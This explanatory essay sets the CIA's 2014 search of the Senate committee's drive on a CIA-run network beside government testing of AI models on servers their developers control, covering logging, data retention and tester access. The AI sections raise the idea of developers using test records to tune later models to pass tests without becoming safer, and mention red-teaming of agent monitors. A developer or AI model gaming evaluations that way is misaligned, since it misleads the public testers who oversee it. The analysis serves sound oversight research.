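# Overseen institutions monitoring their overseers, from the CIA's 2014 Senate computer search to AI testing

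## Oversight carried out on the overseen institution's own computers

Parliamentary committees, auditors and regulators examine institutions that hold most of the relevant evidence themselves. When that evidence is secret, very large or commercially valuable, the institution being inspected (the overseen) may let the inspecting body (the overseer) work on it only through the institution's own computers. This can give the overseer access to material it would otherwise never see. But whoever administers a computer can usually record what its users do, including the files they open, the words they search for and the messages they write to each other. The institution can use these records to learn what its inspectors suspect and what they are likely to ask next.

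The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversees the CIA. Starting in 2009, its staff read millions of pages of CIA documents on a network that the CIA ran. In January 2014, CIA employees searched the part of that network set aside for the Senate. A similar arrangement now exists in AI testing. Government bodies test new AI models before their public release, often by sending questions to servers that the model's developer controls.

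### Senate staff in a CIA building

The CIA began detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects under its programme in 2002. In her speech *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, Dianne Feinstein (2014), the committee's chair, traced the Senate inquiry to December 2007, when the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some of its first interrogations. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, assured the committee that cables described the same events and offered to let its staff read them. Two staff members did so at the CIA on nights and weekends over many months. In early 2009 they reported conditions far harsher than the CIA had described, and on 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review.

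The committee wanted the CIA to deliver the documents to its own office, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, offered instead to make them available at a secure site in northern Virginia. The committee accepted the offer, on conditions that the two sides set out in an exchange of letters. The CIA would provide a "stand-alone computer system" with a network drive "segregated from CIA networks". Within the CIA, only information technology staff would have access to it, and they could not share information from it with other CIA personnel without the committee's authorisation.

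The CIA installed the network, known as RDINet (for Rendition, Detention and Interrogation), in June 2009. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), RDINet served both the CIA personnel who reviewed documents before release and the Senate staff who received them. Each group had its own shared drives. The Senate's privacy therefore depended on a partition inside a network that the CIA ran, and on the promise in the letters.

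The Senate staff used this network to work on the documents as well as read them. The documents arrived without an index and eventually ran to more than 6.2 million pages, so the staff asked the CIA for an electronic search tool. They copied important documents to their own drive, where, Feinstein said, the committee also kept internal work and communications. A person with access to that drive could have seen which pages the investigators thought mattered. That would have been more revealing to the CIA than the pages themselves, because it had already hired outside contractors to go through each one several times before release, partly to catch material that the president might claim as privileged.

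### Government testers and unreleased models

A government tester is a state body that measures what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards work. Pre-deployment testing takes place before the developer releases the model. The main testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

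The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, describes several kinds of test. In some, software sends the model questions and grades the answers. In others, the model works as an agent, using tools to attempt a task with many steps, such as finding hidden text in a target computer system. Specialists also probe models by hand, and some studies compare volunteers who have the model's help with volunteers who have only existing tools such as internet search. The topics tested include chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks and a model's ability to act without human control.

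The US body is small for its task. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and found that it had stopped publishing its research. It has still completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

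Governments accept access on the developer's terms partly because testers need things only the developer can give. The AI Security Institute asks for a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and the means to train the model further. Another reason is the value of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model independently. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside evaluators struggle to obtain weights because they represent a very large investment and may be dangerous in the wrong hands. Testers also have limited leverage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the leading systems is often limited to sending inputs and receiving outputs, and that it depends on the developer's discretion. It treats CAISI and UK AISI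 as examples of deeper access, so the government testers have more access than most.

The Senate committee had more authority over the CIA than a tester working under a voluntary agreement has over a company, but it still agreed to work in the CIA's building. The practical pressure was similar in both cases because the overseen institution held the material and preferred to keep it where it was.

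It is hard to tell how far the American tests still follow this pattern. The May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, which may sometimes mean using government-controlled machines. CAISI also has a part in a voluntary federal framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The White House finalised that framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the framework provides about test records.

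Most outside evaluators have worked through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Some now work inside the companies. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. To protect trade secrets during such visits, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer might supervise the evaluators and limit what they take away. Both measures have counterparts in Virginia, where the 2009 letters required CIA reviewers to check documents before Senate staff took them back to Capitol Hill.

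### Collecting, reading and using records

A log is a stored record of what a user did on a system, including queries, responses, files opened, times and account names. In disputes about logs, people often fail to distinguish three acts that need different protections.

Monitoring an overseer can involve three steps, which are collecting, reading and using information. Software collects it in a log automatically, usually for every user, and this can happen without anyone intending to monitor the overseer. Reading happens when a person or a program examines the log. Using means acting on what the reading revealed, for example by accusing the inspectors of misconduct or preparing for their next visit.

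An institution can permit one of these acts and restrict the next. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy in force since 9 June 2026, does this for business customers who use its most capable models. Anthropic collects all their prompts and the models' outputs and keeps them for 30 days. By default no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Under such a rule, anyone who can inspect the access log can see that the data was read. The rule gives less protection against use of what a reviewer has read, because that use leaves no comparable trace.

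Collection matters even if nobody reads the records at first, since a reason to read them may arise later. Collecting and reading are also harder to separate now that software can analyze records for a company. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which automated tools look for misuse across many related requests and send OpenAI staff only the category and severity of an alert, not the text. The company still learns something about the user, and it learns more when the categories are more specific.

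An institution may monitor its network to find intruders and leaks or to learn an inspector's plans, and the same log can serve both purposes. Anthropic's stated reason for the 30-day rule is that some attacks show up only across many requests. A person trying to defeat a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A government tester checking those safeguards may do the same. If the developer's security staff compare the requests to look for an attack, they will also see the design of the test.

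On the Virginia network, too, ordinary security monitoring and a ban on watching the inspectors applied to the same equipment. Dilanian (2014), in *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying*, cited a Senate aide who said that the committee's computers were on a CIA network subject to agency monitoring, while the CIA had agreed not to scrutinise the Senate's side of it. Only the purpose of a search and the rules about who could see its results could separate security monitoring from surveillance of the inspectors.

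### How a query reaches a hosted model

A hosted model runs on machines its developer owns or rents, and users reach it over the internet. When a tester checks whether such a model can find a flaw in software, the tester's program reads the question from a file, adds the model's name and a secret key that identifies the account, encrypts the request so that no one along the route can read it, and sends it.

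That protection ends when the request reaches a server at the edge of the developer's system, which removes the encryption. This server may belong to another firm. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that Cloudflare's service does this for requests to its US and European regional addresses. The developer's software then checks the key, records the account and the amount of text for billing, and passes the question to a machine with specialised chips, which runs the model. There the text becomes a series of numbers from which the model computes its answer. Safety software may examine the question and the answer on the way. The answer goes back over an encrypted connection, and the tester's program grades it.

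In an agent test, the model repeatedly proposes a command, and the tester's software runs it and sends back the result. Each new request usually includes the whole conversation so far, so the developer's servers can receive a step-by-step account of the test from one long task.

Trask and colleagues stress that testing through the model owner's API therefore exposes the prompts to the owner in plain text. Whether a copy survives depends on the part of the system. OpenAI documents the following parts.

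| Where a copy can remain | What it holds, and for how long by default | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Prompts, responses and the verdicts of safety software, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it | OpenAI leaves out customer content, with narrow exceptions |
| Application state (data a feature needs in order to work) | Varies: at least 30 days for responses in one common interface; until deletion for uploaded files and stored conversations | OpenAI keeps none for eligible features; other features may still store it |
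| Cache on the machines that run the model | Encrypted intermediate results of the computation, for at most 24 hours | May remain |
| System data | Account details, usage statistics and billing records, without the content of queries | Outside the promise, which concerns content |

The tester's choice of tools affects what data the company keeps. OpenAI's interface for running evaluations, for instance, keeps its data until someone deletes it and is not eligible for zero data retention. A tester can avoid leaving that copy by sending the same questions through the ordinary interface for single responses.

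### Zero data retention

Zero data retention is a setting under which the developer promises not to store a user's inputs or the model's outputs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines it as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" after the answer is returned to the customer. Before then, the developer's machines still process the text in readable form.

Zero retention has exceptions that matter to a government tester. Anthropic may still keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. Such systems are designed to catch questions about pathogens or break-ins to computer networks, which make up a large part of what a government tester sends. Anthropic's newest models, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 onwards, require 30-day retention and are not available under its original zero-retention terms without express authorisation. It now also offers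 eligible organisations an arrangement in which the safety data goes to the customer's own storage. OpenAI has presented its automated alert system as a way to keep offering zero retention, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) points out this difference between the two companies. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. These terms are for commercial customers, and a government may negotiate its own.

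The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wanted terms of this kind early on, naming "non-logging guarantees" as one way to protect its tests. It wished to share enough with companies for them to trust its results and fix problems, without revealing its full method. But a tester cannot inspect the machines that such a guarantee covers. Trask and colleagues observe that a provider of computing power can in theory see all the data on its computers, and that contracts and zero-logging systems may fail by accident as well as by design. If a misconfigured server logged the tests despite the guarantee, the tester would see nothing different on its own screens.

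The CIA had also made its commitment in writing. What did its employees look at in January 2014, who authorized it, and why did the official inquiries into the search disagree? Have other inspected bodies exploited what they knew about their inspectors? In AI testing, how much could a developer learn from the records of a government test, and could it use them to make a later model do better on the next test without making it safer? Which records does security require, and which does the law allow? Can a tester question a model without its developer seeing the questions?

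## How the CIA searched the Senate committee's drive in January 2014

Most of the public evidence about the search comes from two internal CIA investigations. The CIA's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, finished one in July 2014 and reported it in *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014). The other was by an accountability board that the CIA's director, John Brennan, convened to consider whether anyone should be disciplined. Its findings are in the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015). Before releasing the reports, the CIA blacked out the names of almost everyone who ordered or carried out the search, and much of the description of its monitoring tools. The released versions therefore identify most of these officers only as lawyers, technicians or security officials, and describe some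 steps only in outline.

### The terms of access to RDINet

The CIA owned all the equipment on RDINet and kept it off Senate property. Senate staff could use the network only at the building in Virginia. According to *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*, a VICE News article based on more than 300 pages of released CIA files, the contractor Centra Technology set up the system under a modified $40 million contract. The committee's Democratic majority staff had one shared drive, and the Republican minority had another. The Republicans withdrew their support within months, so the majority's drive held nearly all the inquiry's work.

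Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who examined the files for VICE News, described the network as one large file server on which different users had different permissions. The accountability board's description matches his. The original plan was for a separate network, but the CIA built a shared one because it made passing documents to the Senate staff easier. As a result, the CIA's technicians could see everything on both sides.

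The rules for entering the Senate's side came from the exchange of letters in June 2009. In his reply of 4 June to Feinstein and Kit Bond, then the committee's vice chairman, Panetta agreed that CIA access to the committee's shared drive would "be limited to CIA information technology staff" unless the committee or its staff authorised more. The network around it had to be open to other CIA employees as well, because they would load and organise documents there and review material the Senate staff wanted to take away. Panetta left any remaining security concerns for the two staffs to resolve.

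Feinstein quoted the promise about the shared drive in a January 2014 letter to Brennan, which the CIA (2023) later released. The board's summary of Panetta's reply omits that promise and quotes only his clarification about the wider network. The omission matters because the January 2014 search reached the shared drive.

The two sides never signed a fuller agreement, but a draft memorandum of 28 May 2009 records how they came to share a network. The committee had told the CIA that it would subpoena unredacted documents, and the CIA decided to supply them, on conditions, to avoid a long court fight. One condition was that the Senate staff write and store all their notes, drafts and reports on the CIA's system. An undated set of operating procedures described these papers as the committee's property, to remain under the committee's exclusive control even after the inquiry ended.

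Each time Senate staff signed in to RDINet, they clicked "OK" on a standard warning that all information on the system belonged to the US government, that their use might be monitored and that they had "no expectation of privacy". The CIA's Counterintelligence Center, which guards the agency against spies and leaks, did monitor the network continuously, as it did other CIA systems. Its tools saved nearly every computer event on the Senate's side.

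The Senate staff had reason to expect some monitoring but may not have known its full extent. The CIA board concluded that they knew or should have known about the monitoring, because it had already caught two of them. In December 2009 it detected one staff member doing something that the released report does not disclose. After further incidents, the CIA referred the matter to its counterespionage group, and that person left the team. In May 2010 it detected another trying to get around a block on printing a sensitive document. But the board could not confirm that anyone had briefed the staff on the CIA's ability to audit their activity, and the inspector general never found signed non-disclosure agreements. The board also accepted that the staff may not have known about one standard monitoring capability, whose description the CIA blacked out.

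### Documents removed in 2010

In May 2010 the Senate staff noticed that documents they had been reading were missing. According to Feinstein, CIA employees at the site first denied removing anything, then blamed technology contractors, and finally said that the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. After a series of meetings, she learned that the CIA had removed documents twice, about 870 in February 2010 and about 50 more in mid-May.

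The accountability board reported that 926 documents were removed in May 2010. Feinstein's two figures add up to about 920, though she said the larger one might count pages. The two accounts therefore nearly agree on the total and differ mainly on when the documents disappeared. The board said the CIA had mixed these documents in with others before checking whether the president might claim them as privileged. White House lawyers then reviewed them, and the CIA put most of them back and withheld those the lawyers considered privileged.

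The episode ended with an apology from the CIA's director of congressional affairs on 17 May 2010 and a promise that it would not happen again. Feinstein understood the promise to cover both removing documents and entering the committee's network without authorisation. The board mentioned only removal, writing that the White House agreed the CIA should not have taken the documents without notice and should not do so again.

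The board also found that CIA staff often checked the Senate's side for particular documents. Sometimes the Senate staff asked them to, as in January 2011, when one staff member thought some cables were missing. At other times the White House wanted to know whether the committee already had a document before claiming privilege over it. The CIA made these narrow checks to keep the delivery of documents in order. In January 2014, without telling the committee, CIA employees used some of the same technical access to find out what the committee's investigators had obtained.

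### What made the CIA suspicious

The CIA was looking for documents known as the Panetta Review. During the Senate inquiry, Panetta had asked CIA staff to summarise the material going to the committee. The CIA marked the summaries internal and privileged and stopped producing them in 2010, when the Justice Department opened its own inquiry into the interrogation programme. Officers called them weekly case reports (WCR) or special review team (SRT) documents, and these abbreviations appeared in the file names.

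Daniel Jones, the main author of the Senate report, came across the summaries on 9 November 2010 while using the network's search tool, according to VICE News. The CIA had installed the tool, a Google device for searching private document collections, at the Senate staff's request. Until April 2013, its settings did not enforce the network's access rules, so a search from the Senate's side could return files from the CIA's side. US officials told VICE News that Jones did not know the summaries were off limits. The CIA had already given the committee thousands of documents with the same "deliberative" markings.

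The fault also affected the Senate's own papers. According to the national security blog emptywheel (2015), a committee staff member warned the CIA on 1 November 2012 that the search tool was indexing the majority staff's work on a shared drive, and asked for this to stop. This was more than a year before the CIA began to suspect a break-in.

Feinstein described the summaries as valuable because they acknowledged serious CIA wrongdoing. The committee approved its report in December 2012, and in June 2013 the CIA responded, disputing some points that its own summaries accepted. By then most of the summaries had disappeared from the part of the network that the Senate staff could access, but the staff had kept copies. The staff took a printed portion, with sensitive names removed, to a safe in the committee's offices. Feinstein said they did so partly because the CIA had previously removed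 documents and destroyed interrogation videotapes.

Three things led a CIA lawyer to suspect that the committee had the summaries. A draft of the Senate report contained language that closely resembled them. A Senate staff member had claimed to have "seen the real response". And on 26 November 2013 Feinstein wrote to Brennan asking for the complete Panetta Review. The lawyer also remembered that in April 2013 Senate staff had obtained a privileged spreadsheet listing CIA videos and had agreed to destroy it.

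The similar wording was weak evidence by itself. Feinstein said that the staff had not relied on the summaries when writing the final report, and both texts drew on the same cables. Her request was stronger evidence, because it showed that she knew the review existed and roughly what it concluded. Senator Mark Udall, another member of the committee, repeated the request at a public hearing in December and in a letter to President Obama on 6 January 2014. White House lawyers confirmed on 7 January that they considered the documents privileged, and the CIA refused the request on 8 January. By most accounts the search began on 9 January.

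### The administrator search

The accountability board divided the CIA's actions in January into three "looks". The first was a search for the summaries. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, a lawyer in the CIA's Office of General Counsel decided, without consulting anyone, that the law allowed it. A second lawyer then told three technicians to use their administrator rights to enter the Senate majority's drive. The CIA blacked out both lawyers' names. Citing US officials, VICE News identified one of the officers involved as Darrin Hostetler, then a deputy general counsel, who had led the CIA's 2013 meetings with the committee about its draft report. If that is right, an official who was disputing the committee's conclusions also helped search its files.

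The CIA board described how a technician carried out the search on about 9 January. The technician first looked through the database of documents that the CIA had officially given the committee and found no file with "WCR" or "SRT" in its name. The technician then ran the Google tool from an administrator's account, which could search the whole network. As expected, this found the summaries on the CIA's side, but it also found copies on a drive belonging to a member of the Senate majority's staff. Finally, the technician searched the file system directly and found copies on one staff member's drive and on the drive that the majority staff shared.

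On 10 January the lawyer asked to be shown how the Senate staff would have seen the documents, and a technician took screenshots of the folder that held them. The lawyers also had the technicians create a "dummy" user account with the same permissions as a member of the Senate majority staff, according to an inspector general's memorandum that VICE News obtained. Officials on both sides also told PBS about a fake Senate account. The account let the CIA run searches and see the results an investigator would have seen.

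The lawyer later told the accountability board that the search was a test of whether the old fault in the search tool still existed, and that it used terms that should return only CIA documents. The lawyer had expected to find that Senate staff could reach the summaries in a folder meant only for the CIA, and was surprised to find copies saved in the committee's own workspace.

Investigators could not establish exactly what happened on which day. The inspector general found that the technicians entered the Senate drive on three occasions between 9 and 12 January. One participant remembered the searches taking place between 6 and 8 January, and leave records show that a person whom the inspector general placed at the search on 9 January was away that day. The inspector general also reported that someone opened "a few" of the files on the 9th, but the board found no support for this in the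 interview notes. The board found no evidence that CIA staff read the committee's emails or drafts at this stage.

### Who had opened or printed the files

Once the lawyers knew that the committee had copies, they wanted to know whether anyone had read, printed or removed them. They asked the CIA's internal monitoring team, part of the Counterintelligence Center, to check the data it had already collected from RDINet for the period from 2009 to the end of 2013. The team did not need to enter the Senate's drive, because its records covered years of activity there. On the evening of 10 January the lawyers also asked whether the Senate staff could have taken paper copies to Capitol Hill.

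The lawyer limited the request to one folder and its subfolders and told the monitoring team not to proceed if that meant searching other parts of the Senate drive. In an email on 13 January, the lawyer stressed that the review was "not a fishing expedition" into the committee's files. The CIA blacked out the words for the type of data that the team supplied, so the public record does not show how detailed the data was.

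It is also unclear whether Brennan ordered this step. The lawyers told the monitoring team that he had. One of them told the accountability board that Brennan had asked three times for certainty about the documents and about whether anyone had printed them, first in his office on the night of 10 January, then by telephone the next afternoon, and again in a doorway on the 13th. The CIA Office of Inspector General found no evidence that Brennan ordered the monitoring request or knew of it when the lawyers made it. The board attributed the confusion to a misunderstanding in which Brennan did not realise what technical work was needed to get the answers he wanted, and the lawyer did not realise that Brennan expected nothing intrusive.

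Both accounts can be partly true, because the inspector general's finding concerns the original request and most of the conversations the lawyer described came later. By the morning of 14 January, the knowledge had spread well beyond the two lawyers. The CIA's executive director met with senior officials that day, and according to the board, everyone present either approved of what the lawyer had done or raised no objection.

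By then the CIA believed that Senate staff had opened the summaries. In a letter to Feinstein on 27 January, which he attached to the CIA's *Message from the Director* (2014), Brennan wrote that the review had found them, apparently on the committee's side, and that staff had accessed them. The CIA kept a log of everything it officially delivered to the committee, and the summaries were not in it. By comparing that log with the monitoring data, the CIA could tell that the summaries had arrived by another route, but not which one.

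### The review that continued after Brennan's order

On the evening of 14 January, Brennan learned how far the work had gone, ordered it to stop, and proposed that the CIA and the committee investigate together instead. By the time his order reached the Counterintelligence Center, the people working on it had gone home, and a manager had to telephone them. One contractor told the inspector general that on 15 and 16 January he was still being told to find out what data existed on the folder and where the documents had come from.

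Another contractor had been checking whether someone inside the CIA had leaked the summaries. He reviewed data that the monitoring tools had already gathered and found no sign of a leak. He suspected that the search tool was misconfigured, but Brennan's order arrived before he could test this.

Meanwhile the CIA's Office of Security was preparing for the joint review. Its technical investigators, known as the Cyber Blue Team, received their task on 15 January. A member of the team said the original instructions called for a full forensic examination of the Senate's systems. Before the team entered any part of the Senate's side, a senior Office of Security official withdrew those instructions and restricted the team to the monitoring data. VICE News wrote that the team penetrated the Senate's network, but the CIA board's more detailed account describes a search of records the CIA already held.

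The committee's security officer then told the CIA's Office of Security that the committee would not take part in a joint review. The Office of Security official asked Brennan's office for permission to continue alone and, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General, went ahead without waiting for an answer. The official told investigators that Brennan's order to stop applied only to the joint investigation, and that an internal review of data the CIA had already collected was part of the office's normal work. The inspector general, however, described the order as covering all investigative activity.

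The Cyber Blue Team found much more than the earlier searches had. It identified by name the Senate staff member who had first opened the restricted documents, and found that this person had accessed at least 166 files. It also found that the documents had gone to four other staff members from 9 November 2010, and that someone had printed them. The final report replaced the staff members' names with codes.

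The team also tried to explain how the documents had reached the Senate's side. A contractor who worked with the team said that someone had gone straight to the folder containing them and copied them to a place the Senate staff could use. He did not know how that person had found the folder. Weaver's reading of the team's report, for VICE News, suggests that the faulty search tool revealed where the CIA's files were and let users open them. Both accounts are consistent with a user running an ordinary search, clicking on a result and saving the file.

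The inspector general found that the investigators conducting this review also ran a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails on RDINet and read some of them. They reconstructed messages from the stored data. The accountability board counted five such messages, all from one staff member, and called this access inappropriate, though it judged that none of the five was important or substantive.

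Outsiders cannot check that judgement, because the CIA blacked out the list of emails in the released report. The CIA board quotes the inspector general as saying that the emails directed other congressional users to "review specific documents", which sounds less trivial. Even a short message like that could show the CIA which papers the committee's investigators considered important. CIA staff read only five emails, but the keyword search had covered every message.

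### The meeting of 15 January

On 15 January, Brennan asked for an urgent meeting with Feinstein and Saxby Chambliss, by then the committee's vice chairman. According to Feinstein, he told them that the CIA had carried out what he called a "search" of the committee's computers. He added that the CIA had found the summaries on the staff's shared drive and that the staff had opened them many times. He planned a further forensic investigation.

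In his letter of 27 January, Brennan emphasized cooperation more in his account of the meeting. He wrote that he had wanted Feinstein's consent and had invited the committee's security director to take part. The reviewers would have no contact with the CIA employees responding to the Senate's report. He also asked for the return of every copy of the summaries. By his account, Feinstein said she had not known her staff already had the documents she was requesting.

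On 17 January Feinstein asked Brennan to suspend any investigation and any further access to the computers, and promised in return that her staff would stay off them while she considered the matter. This interrupted the investigators' access to their own files, days after they had become the subject of an inquiry. On 23 January she sent him twelve questions, including who had suggested the search, whether he had approved it, which parts of the network it covered and whether it had included internal communications.

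He replied four days later but did not address the questions individually. He called the CIA's work a "limited review" and repeated the restrictions that the lawyer had given the monitoring team. He did not mention the Office of Security's separate review or the keyword search of emails. VICE News reported that CIA investigators had already found the faulty search tool, but that he did not tell Feinstein about it.

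One technical statement in Brennan's letter conflicts with later evidence. In a footnote, he wrote that the system's design prevented anyone from searching for file names across the entire network, and that CIA reviewers should not have been able to see the Senate's side unless they found and exploited a weakness. But the accountability board found that a technician with administrator access had run such a search about two weeks earlier. The design may still have prevented ordinary users from doing so.

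The full committee sent a longer list of fourteen questions on 27 March. One asked whether the CIA had considered any way to find the documents without searching the committee's computers. Brennan put off answering until the official inquiries had finished, and in 2015, according to VICE News, he referred Feinstein to the accountability board's report.

### The crimes report against Senate staff

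Within weeks, both sides' conduct had been referred to the Justice Department. The CIA's inspector general began investigating agency employees at the end of January. His office reported possible violations of two federal laws, one against unauthorised access to computers and one against intercepting communications. He told the committee about the investigation on 4 February.

On 7 February the CIA's acting general counsel, whom VICE News identified as Robert Eatinger, filed a crimes report about the Senate staff. He alleged that they may have exploited a weakness in RDINet's software to reach the summaries, which would break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the same law the inspector general had cited against CIA employees. According to VICE News, the report described a search by a staff member that "appeared intended to reach into" a part of the system closed to that person.

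The CIA Office of Inspector General later found no factual basis for the allegation. It traced the report to inaccurate information that the two lawyers behind the January searches had given to the Office of Security, and found that the security team's results did not support the allegation. The accountability board disputed this, saying that the Cyber Blue Team had supplied the facts. But the team's evidence that a staff member opened and copied files does not show that the person knew the files were off limits. The person may have reached them innocently because of the search tool's fault, and Senate staff had reported a problem with the tool in 2012.

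Feinstein objected to the referral's contents and to Eatinger having written it. From 2004 to 2009 he had been the chief lawyer of the CIA unit that ran the interrogation programme, and she said that the Senate's study mentioned him more than 1,600 times. She called the referral "a potential effort to intimidate this staff", who were then finishing the revisions needed to declassify parts of the study. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, wrote to the attorney general about the same conflict of interest. He called the idea that staff with no technical training had hacked the CIA's classified networks "so absurd as to be comical".

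Whatever the author's motive, the report exposed the staff to a possible criminal case. The accusation against them relied partly on records that the CIA kept to protect a secret network. The staff were investigating the CIA, and the agency had still not asked the committee how it obtained the documents.

### Feinstein's speech and Brennan's denial

Feinstein tried for two months to settle the matter in private. Press reports about the search began to appear in early March, some repeating anonymous claims that her staff had broken into the CIA's computers. She responded on the Senate floor on the morning of 11 March 2014, in a speech for which Reid had secured an hour (Congressional Record, 2014).

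Much of what the public then knew about the affair came from Feinstein's speech. She described the 2009 letters, the documents removed in 2010 and how her staff had found the Panetta Review with the CIA's own search tool. She said she did not know whether the CIA had made the review available by accident or on purpose, or whether a whistleblower had done so. She argued that the CIA's search might have violated the constitutional separation of powers, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and an executive order that bars the CIA from domestic surveillance. She had asked for an apology and an admission that the search was inappropriate, and had received neither.

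At that point she did not know everything the CIA had done. Brennan had told her about the search at the January meeting, but her questions about its scope were still unanswered. Only later investigations and press reports made public the keyword search of emails, the 166 files and the dummy account.

Brennan was due to speak at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the same day. The interviewer, Andrea Mitchell of NBC News, told him that Feinstein had accused the CIA of hacking into the committee's computers to obstruct its inquiry. "Nothing could be further from the truth," he replied, according to the transcript in the council's *CIA Director Brennan Denies Hacking Allegations*. "We wouldn't do that." He predicted that the facts would disprove claims of "spying and monitoring and hacking". He said he had referred the matter to the inspector general and that the president could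 decide whether to keep him in his job.

That afternoon Brennan sent CIA employees a message with his letter of 27 January attached. The letter acknowledged that the CIA had checked the Senate's side for the documents and had used audit data to see whether anyone had opened them. His denial could therefore be accurate only if "hacking" excluded a search by people who already had administrator access. His prediction about monitoring is harder to defend, because the audit data he cited came from monitoring the network.

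The inspector general's findings in July led Brennan to apologise to Feinstein and Chambliss. In September, when reporters asked about his statements in March, he denied lying and, as The Intercept (2014) reported, "carefully parsed" what he had said.

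## Why the investigators disagreed and nobody was punished

Two internal CIA inquiries examined the same five employees and reached opposite conclusions. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, found that all five had acted improperly. That December an accountability board found that they had acted reasonably and recommended no punishment. The board read Buckley's report and his office's interview summaries, took written responses from the five, and interviewed them, Brennan and other officials. Buckley and the board disagreed mainly about what the CIA had promised the committee in 2009 and how far a suspected security breach excused the search.

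### The inspector general's findings

Buckley gave Brennan his classified report on 18 July. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly entered the Senate majority's shared drive or caused others to enter it. It believed the letters of June 2009 had created a "common understanding" that only CIA technicians could enter the drive, and only to keep the network running, which did not include looking for documents on a lawyer's behalf. Buckley's investigators later told the accountability board that none of the five belonged to a unit with authority to investigate anyone.

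The office also faulted the three technicians for a lack of candour, because in their first interviews they did not mention the searches they had run for the lawyers. It found no factual basis for the crimes report against Senate staff. It called the later review by the CIA's Office of Security, which included the keyword search of emails, "limited and incomplete".

On 31 July the CIA inspector general's office released a one-page summary at the request of the congressional intelligence committees. Benjamin Wittes, who edited the national security site Lawfare, reprinted it in full in *On the CIA Inspector General's Findings* (2014). He had stayed out of the dispute because the two sides contested the facts, but he called the summary "a very upsetting read".

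According to the summary, the Office of Security did not know that Brennan had ordered the review of Senate staff to stop. But in the full report, the official in charge thought the order covered only the joint investigation, and so must have known about it. This discrepancy affects how blame is assigned.

### The accountability board

Brennan commissioned the board on 6 August 2014. Its chairman was Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator who had served on the intelligence committee. The other members were Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, and three senior CIA officers, according to statements the CIA (2015) published with the findings. VICE News reported that one of the three officers was a lawyer from the Office of General Counsel, where the two lawyers under review also worked.

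Bauer, a member of the board, had been White House counsel in May 2010, when the CIA removed documents from the Senate's side of the network. According to Dianne Feinstein's office, he met her about it, and he and the CIA promised that there would be no more unauthorised access. Feinstein later accused the CIA of breaking that promise.

The board asked whether each employee had acted unreasonably, not what the best course would have been, so any doubt about the rules helped the employees. It found a good deal of doubt, because nobody had written down what the CIA should do if it suspected a security breach on the shared network. It thought the lawyer who ordered the searches was right to confirm the suspicion before reporting it, since a false accusation against Senate staff would have embarrassed the CIA. It called the technicians' use of their administrator rights "arguably unorthodox"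 but accepted that they were following a lawyer's instructions.

The CIA board was most convincing when it rejected the finding about candour. Buckley's office had not recorded or transcribed the interviews. The first ones were very short and mostly about other technical matters, and the investigators had deliberately asked general questions. The investigators said the technicians gave the relevant details once "confronted with the evidence", but one investigator could not remember what that evidence was. The lawyers had also openly admitted ordering the searches, so the technicians had little reason to conceal them. They may still have held something back, but the surviving notes cannot prove it.

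The board cleared the lawyer of supplying false information for the crimes report, but did not show that the accusation against Senate staff was true. The two inquiries also disagreed about Robert Eatinger, the acting general counsel who signed the report. Buckley's office said Eatinger had already withdrawn from matters about the interrogation programme and so knew little of the details. Eatinger told the board that he withdrew only after Feinstein's speech in March and had taken an active part throughout. If so, he knew more when he accused the Senate staff than Buckley believed.

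### Feinstein's list of errors

Bayh and Bauer briefed Feinstein on the morning of 14 January 2015. According to VICE News, she and her staff told Bayh they had found 15 errors and omissions in the report, and he promised to correct some of them. The CIA published the report a few hours later without the corrections. Feinstein's office then published its list of the errors and omissions.

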